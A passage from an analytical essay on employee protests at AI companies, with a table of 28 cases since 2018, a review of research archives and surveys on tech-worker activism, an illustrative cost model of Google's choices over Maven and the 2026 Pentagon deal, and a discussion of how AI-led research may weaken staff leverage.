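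One objection to these campaigns is that nobody elected the employees. Satya Nadella made a similar point in 2019, when he told Microsoft's protesters that the company should not withhold technology from elected governments. The objection is harder to answer when staff try to bind a whole industry, because a government could no longer hire a willing competitor. The July signatories avoided it by asking the government to decide. A private agreement between two unions would still face the objection, though it might give governments time to act.

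Staff persuaded by these arguments may not have long to organise. Alexander warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027, after which a threat to strike would have little effect. Labour law moves slowly by comparison. After Google's 2019 dismissals, the formal complaint alone took about a year.

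## How often dissent has changed a decision

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often employee protests and resignations have changed decisions at AI companies. The answer depends heavily on which changes are credited to the employees.

### Twenty-eight cases

The table below covers cases since 2018 in which current or recent staff openly asked a company that develops AI to change a specific decision. The decision had to involve the company's AI, its leaders or how it treats its staff, and ordinary pay disputes don't count. A staff campaign against two companies at once counts as two cases because each company made its own choice.

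This rule excludes some well-known episodes. Anthropic's founders made no public demands before they left OpenAI, and the July 2026 letter on slowing AI was addressed to the US government. OpenAI's exit agreements are a borderline case. Former employees exposed the terms without publishing a formal demand, but it was obvious what they wanted.

Staff get strong credit if the company probably would not have acted without them, mixed credit if other pressures may have mattered as much, and weak credit if the company probably had enough other reasons to act.

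| Year | Company | What staff wanted | How many | Outcome | Credit | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Cancel Project Maven | About 4,000 | Reversal | Strong | Yes, but Google signed a broader military deal in 2026 |
| 2018 | Google | Never build warfare technology | About 4,000 | Lapsed gain | Mixed | No, the pledge went in 2025 |
| 2018 | Microsoft | End its work for immigration officers | Hundreds | No visible change | – | – |
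| 2018 | Amazon | Stop selling face recognition to police | About 450 | Concession (2020) | Weak | So far |
| 2018 | Google | Cancel the Dragonfly search engine | Hundreds | Reversal | Mixed | Yes |
| 2018 | Microsoft | Not bid for the JEDI military contract | Unknown | No visible change | – | – |
| 2018 | Google | Handle harassment better and end forced arbitration | 20,000 | Concession | Mixed | Yes |
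| 2019 | Microsoft | Cancel the Army headset contract | About 250 | No visible change | – | – |
| 2019 | Google | Remove a member of its ethics council | More than 2,000 | Reversal | Strong | Yes |
| 2019 | Google | Reinstate two suspended organisers | About 200 | No visible change | – | – |
| 2020 | Google | Account for Timnit Gebru's treatment and protect research | 2,695 | No visible change | – | – |
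| 2021 | Google | Leave Project Nimbus | More than 90 at first | No visible change | – | – |
| 2021 | Amazon | Leave Project Nimbus | More than 300 | No visible change | – | – |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Reinstate Sam Altman | 747 | Reversal | Strong | Yes |
| 2024 | Microsoft | Make its image generator safe | 1 | Concession | Mixed | Unknown |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Stop silencing people who leave | A few | Reversal | Strong | Yes |
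| 2024 | Google | End military access to DeepMind's technology | About 200 | No visible change | – | – |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Give safety research more computing power | 1 | No visible change | – | – |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Let staff warn outsiders of dangers | 11 | Concession | Weak | So far |
| 2024 | Microsoft | End its Israeli military contracts | Unknown | Concession (2025) | Weak | So far |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Keep the nonprofit in control | About 12 | Concession | Weak | So far |
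| 2026 | OpenAI | Hold Anthropic's limits on military use | About 90 | Concession | Mixed | Too early to say |
| 2026 | Google | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | About 1,000 | No visible change | – | – |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Keep manipulative advertising out of ChatGPT | 1 | No visible change | – | – |
| 2026 | Meta | Stop recording staff's computer use | More than 1,600 | Concession | Strong | Too early to say |
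| 2026 | Anthropic | Slow AI development | Unknown | Concession | Mixed | Too early to say |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Slow AI development | Unknown | Concession | Mixed | Partly carried out |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Admit outside assessors and keep AI reasoning readable | 3 | Concession | Weak | Partly carried out |

Staff got something in 17 of the 28 cases (61%): five reversals, 11 concessions and one gain that lapsed. Some of the concessions are tiny. Meta, for example, kept its recording programme but now lets employees pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time, according to Bansal. Staff get strong credit for that concession because the programme affected them directly and few outsiders had much reason to fight it.

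Several grades are debatable, and changing them moves the total a long way.

| Way of counting | Cases with some gain |
|---|---|
| As graded above | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| Also count Google's new procedures after Gebru left, OpenAI's safety committee after Jan Leike resigned, and the non-binding limits in Google's Pentagon agreement | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| Add the 2026 letters at Amazon and Microsoft against the Pentagon's terms, as failures | 17 of 30 (57%) |
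| Treat gains with weak credit as failures | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Count only gains with strong credit | 5 of 28 (18%) |

The Amazon and Microsoft letters are not in the main table because little is known about who signed them. Both companies accepted terms similar to Google's, as Nolan reported.

Estimates vary mostly because people disagree about who caused the change, since it is usually clear whether a company changed its decision. Someone could honestly say either that staff win more often than they lose or that they have clearly won only five times in eight years.

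Three of the five reversals happened at Google, all by July 2019. The other two happened at OpenAI, and both times employees were protecting their own shares. No case that began after 2019 ended with a company cancelling a whole product or contract because its staff objected.

Large groups of staff were no more likely than small ones to gain something. Staff gained something in five of the seven cases with about 1,000 people or more, and in five of the seven with fewer than 20. The evidence for crediting staff with the result is strong in three of the large cases but only one of the small ones. Small groups mostly got what they wanted when someone more powerful, such as a state attorney general, wanted it too.

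### Protests that nobody hears about

The 28 cases are the ones that reporters and researchers noticed, and studies often count the same famous ones. Project Maven appears in nearly every study. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) includes it among three successful campaigns chosen as illustrations.

Another of their three successes is easy to overstate. After Donald Trump talked about a database of Muslims during his 2016 campaign, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build one. Google, Microsoft, IBM and others then made similar commitments, and the government did not pursue the idea. But none of these companies is known to have agreed to build such a database, so it's hard to say what decision the workers changed.

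Their third campaign supports the opposite conclusion. The table gives dissent weak credit for Amazon's 2020 pause on police use of face recognition because IBM and Microsoft acted in the same week. Boag and colleagues trace the pause to four years of academic studies, civil rights campaigns and staff letters. They argue that companies under sudden pressure adopted a solution that researchers and activists had already worked out. On that view, a letter that fails in 2018 can still affect what happens in 2020. A paper on corporate governance summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) also credits several groups together, including investors.

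Other successes never become public, because a manager who gives way to a few employees in a meeting usually has no reason to tell anyone. Reporters eventually heard about one such case, the "Group of Nine" at Google. During the Maven protest, these nine influential engineers refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all the others, which Google needed to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secure contracts. Boag and colleagues write that the refusal surprised the engineers' bosses, who did not want to alienate them.

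Companies rarely admit to yielding to employees, even when the protest is public. Microsoft's president credited *The Guardian*, not his own staff, when the company cut off services to an Israeli military unit. But complaints that companies ignore also go unrecorded, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the rate among known cases.

### Larger counts across the technology industry

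Researchers have assembled much bigger collections of protests, but they mostly recorded what workers did, not whether the protests succeeded. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) built the best-known archive, *Collective Action in Tech*, which held 506 actions by March 2023. Most have nothing to do with AI, such as walkouts at Amazon warehouses, strikes by food couriers and union drives at Apple shops.

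Some of those disputes had much clearer results than the ones over AI. In January 2022, moderators who checked Facebook posts for the contractor Accenture protested against an order to return to the office, and Accenture reversed it. The workers wanted one thing, their employer could easily grant it, and no government or customer was involved.

Anway used the same archive in *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power* and reported that over 80% of the past decade's actions had occurred since 2019, with one in 2012 and nearly 70 in 2021. Some of that growth may reflect more press interest. The people behind Collective Action in Tech say openly that they want to build workers' power, but they publish their criteria, and other researchers have used their data.

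In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) found that 25 of the more than 300 actions in the archive between 2010 and 2020 concerned AI. Ten of the 25 were protests against particular corporate contracts. They counted only actions by at least two people, so they would have missed a lone resignation. They also searched only English-language news, and 58% of all the actions in the archive took place at seven American companies.

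The archive also suggests that it is mainly white-collar workers who protest over how technology is used. Boag and colleagues found an "ethics" label on 49.8% of the white-collar entries and 8.6% of the blue-collar ones. Warehouse workers mostly protested over their own pay and safety.

Two later studies come closer to explaining results. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examined 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which AI had harmed workers, for example through software that managed them unfairly, and whether the employer had fixed the technology, stopped using it or paid compensation. Workers with recognised expertise or scarce skills were more likely to get a fix. Others were much less likely to get one and had to rely on courts or regulators.

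This supports Belfield's view that scarcity gives AI staff their bargaining power. But the people in these incidents were objecting to harm they had suffered themselves, and an employer may find that harder to dismiss than an objection to a military contract.

In the other study, *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found that labour activism became more likely at a technology company six months to a year after its workers had protested over social issues. They argue that the first protest builds solidarity among participants and brings them into conflict with management. A petition that fails to stop a contract may therefore still help to start a union, an effect that a count of reversed decisions would not include.

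### Abdalla's study of Google and Microsoft

Most of the archives leave out people who act alone. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, included them, but covered only Google and Microsoft. His search of American newspapers up to March 2025 found 11,859 articles. Two people screened the titles, read 1,201 articles in full and kept 154, which described 153 separate actions.

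| Most common types of action | Number | Most common causes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous leaks to the press | 33 (22%) | Pay, benefits and employment status | 43 (28%) |
| Petitions and internal discussion | 33 (22%) | Diversity and identity | 24 (16%) |
| Lawsuits against the employer | 25 (16%) | Palestinians and opposition to war | 22 (14%) |
| | | Sexual harassment | 15 (10%) |

Before 2015 most of the actions were lawsuits and leaks. Petitions, public protests and resignations later became common. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell at both companies. Abdalla suggests that the companies' crackdowns on protest may have caused the decline, but also notes that newspapers may have lost interest.

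That second explanation matters because press archives miss many actions. When Abdalla compared his list with the Collective Action in Tech archive, only about 40% of the actions overlapped. The two lists had different rules, but such a small overlap suggests neither is close to complete. The fall is also consistent with Anway's rising totals, since couriers and warehouse workers can become more active while Google's engineers become less so.

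Abdalla then asked current and recent employees of the two companies, all of whom had taken part in protests, to compare 37 possible actions. They saw four at a time and chose the one with the most impact and the one with the least. An action's score is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as most impactful minus the share in which they chose it as least. If a strike appeared in eight sets and a respondent chose it as most impactful in five and least in one, it would score 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5. They rated risk the same way.

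Riskier actions generally got higher scores for impact, with a correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The activists thought strikes and disruptive protests were the most powerful and dangerous kinds of protest. They also rated leaking highly, especially under one's own name. As a group, resignations ranked second for risk but in the lower half for impact, though resigning in protest scored much better than leaving quietly. The activists put lawsuits and complaints to regulators near the bottom for impact. They thought starting a competing company was powerful and fairly safe.

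These ratings measure what activists believe rather than what happened, and only five people completed the full set. Their rankings were very consistent, but people who have read the same news and joined the same campaigns can easily share a mistake. For example, they rated complaints to regulators poorly, yet two attorneys general did more than any petition to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control. They also gave violence and sabotage the highest scores for both impact and risk, although none of the gains among the 28 cases involved either.

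Abdalla concludes that the movement needs a "radical flank", a more extreme group that makes moderate protesters look reasonable by comparison. He acknowledges that the research is mixed and that one study found violent flanks brought more repression. The nonviolent Nimbus sit-ins of 2024 are also a discouraging example, because Google gave no sign afterwards of being more willing to listen to the moderates.

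### Whether staff are losing their power

In December 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, called the record of pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved. Wiblin says this is because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because managers fear that if staff come to see the company as the villain, it will struggle to keep them and hire others.

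*Fortune*'s account in May 2026 was much gloomier. Current and former Google employees told the magazine that threats of resignation and a petition with thousands of names would no longer be enough. One DeepMind researcher hoped only to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more openness from management, whereas in 2018 Google's staff had asked for a permanent ban on building warfare technology.

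Wiblin and Nolan disagree partly because Wiblin includes pressure from journalists, experts and campaigners, while Nolan was writing about employees. In one of Wiblin's examples, Anthropic had circulated a draft law under which the federal government could stop a dangerous training run only if the commerce secretary persuaded one court in Washington. Any order would expire after 45 days. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited the states' powers, though the new version apparently would not let them halt a model. Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to speak up as well, but much of the pressure had come from outside the company.

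Nolan and Wiblin are also looking at different kinds of decision. Of the 18 cases since 2020 in the main table, six were about military or government customers, and staff won some concession in two of them. In the other 12, mostly about safety promises, employment terms and company control, staff won some concession in nine. So Nolan's account fits the military and government cases and Wiblin's fits most of the rest, although promises are easier to make and to abandon.

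The contract cases also cast some doubt on the idea that staff used to be powerful. Staff got something in two of the five cases from 2018 and 2019, almost the same rate as since, and they deserve little credit for one of those two, Amazon's pause on police use of face recognition. Maven was an exception even then, and people who compare 2026 with 2018 are often comparing it with that one victory.

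### The price of giving in

The calculation below compares what Google stood to lose by giving in to employees and what it risked by refusing, first over Maven and then over the 2026 Pentagon agreement. The contract values and signature counts come from published reports, but everything marked "assumed" is invented, so the result is only an illustration.

| | Maven, 2018 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
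|---|---|---|
| Reported value of the contract | $9 million | Up to $200 million |
| Profit lost by giving in (30% margin assumed) | $2.7 million | $60 million |
| Expected loss of other business (assumed) | $30 million | $100 million |
| Total cost of giving in | $32.7 million | $160 million |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Resignations that would cost as much ($1 million each, assumed) | 33 | 160 |
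| As a share of those who signed | 0.8% | 16% |

For 2018, the other business is the $10 billion JEDI contract. According to Boag and colleagues, many people saw Maven as a trial run for it. The $30 million is the profit Google could expect to lose if dropping Maven made it one percentage point less likely to win JEDI, at the same 30% margin. The 2026 figure is based on an assumed 5% chance that the government would punish a refusal in ways that cost Google $2 billion in profit.

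On these numbers, Google's managers in 2018 had to worry if even one signatory in a hundred might leave, whereas in 2026 they could ignore the letter unless they expected about one in six to leave. Only a handful of people are known to have resigned over the agreement.

The government's reaction affects the result more than the contract does. If managers put the chance of government punishment at 25%, giving in to the signatories would cost $560 million, and more than half of them would have to leave before refusing cost as much. If there were no such risk, 60 departures, or 6% of the signatories, would be enough. Nobody outside Google knows what its managers believed, but the managers had just watched the Pentagon try to exclude Anthropic.

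The cost of replacing each person matters just as much, so how serious a threat a letter poses depends on who signs it. If each person cost Google $10 million to replace, 16 resignations would equal the $160 million cost of giving in. At $200,000 each, it would take 800.

### Pay, layoffs and shares

A few researchers have become far more expensive to replace since Belfield wrote. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Offers that large suggest that losing a leading researcher could badly hurt a company. The Group of Nine is an example of what a few such people can do by refusing work together.

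Very high pay also gives people more to lose by leaving. An engineer on $300,000 a year who resigns can probably find similar work, but someone who would forfeit $20 million in shares may decide to stay and object quietly, or not at all. Companies often pay the most to keep the employees whose departure would do the most damage, which may make those employees less likely to resign in protest.

Most technology workers are in a weaker position. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told *Fortune* that companies wanted to move money into AI and believed it might replace engineers. She also said technology staff had never organised very well, because their employers had usually treated them well. If she is right, they lost much of their individual power before they had organised to act collectively.

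But growing insecurity in the technology industry has also pushed workers to form unions, according to Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 44 organisers among American technology workers. Layoffs make it riskier for one engineer to threaten to leave, but they also give many engineers a shared reason to bargain. It is unclear which effect is stronger at AI companies, where the most senior researchers have little to fear from layoffs and ordinary engineers have much more.

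Anthropic's share offering could also discourage employees from protesting at first and make it easier later, because employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before selling their shares. Suppose a researcher holds $4 million in shares that she can't sell yet. A public protest that lowered the price by 5% would cost her $200,000. Once she has sold the shares, the same protest would cost her nothing, and she could live without a salary for years. Companies know this and usually grant new shares to people they want to keep.

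Employees who own shares can also put proposals to a shareholder vote. Amazon employees did this over climate change in 2019 and lost, though Amazon published a climate plan four months later. The same method would probably achieve little at Google, where the two founders control a majority of the votes.

### When AI does more of the research

All of this assumes that companies need people to build their models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

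Neither company's figures show how many people it could do without. Anthropic's staff still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. OpenAI also judged its own progress, and people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Both companies also benefit if investors believe the technology is improving quickly.

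Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and 100 of them stop work. If people do all the work, output falls by 10%. If AI does 26% of the work and keeps running without them, output falls by 7.4%, so the strike is still a serious problem. If AI does 90%, output falls by only 1%.

Even the 7.4% may be too low for now, because if the 100 strikers were the people who set the AI's tasks and checked its results, much of its work would stop too. Automation could therefore make some researchers more powerful for a while, because each would be responsible for more of the company's output. A company that needed only a few dozen such people would depend heavily on each of them, but its managers could also choose them carefully and pay them enough to discourage them from leaving.
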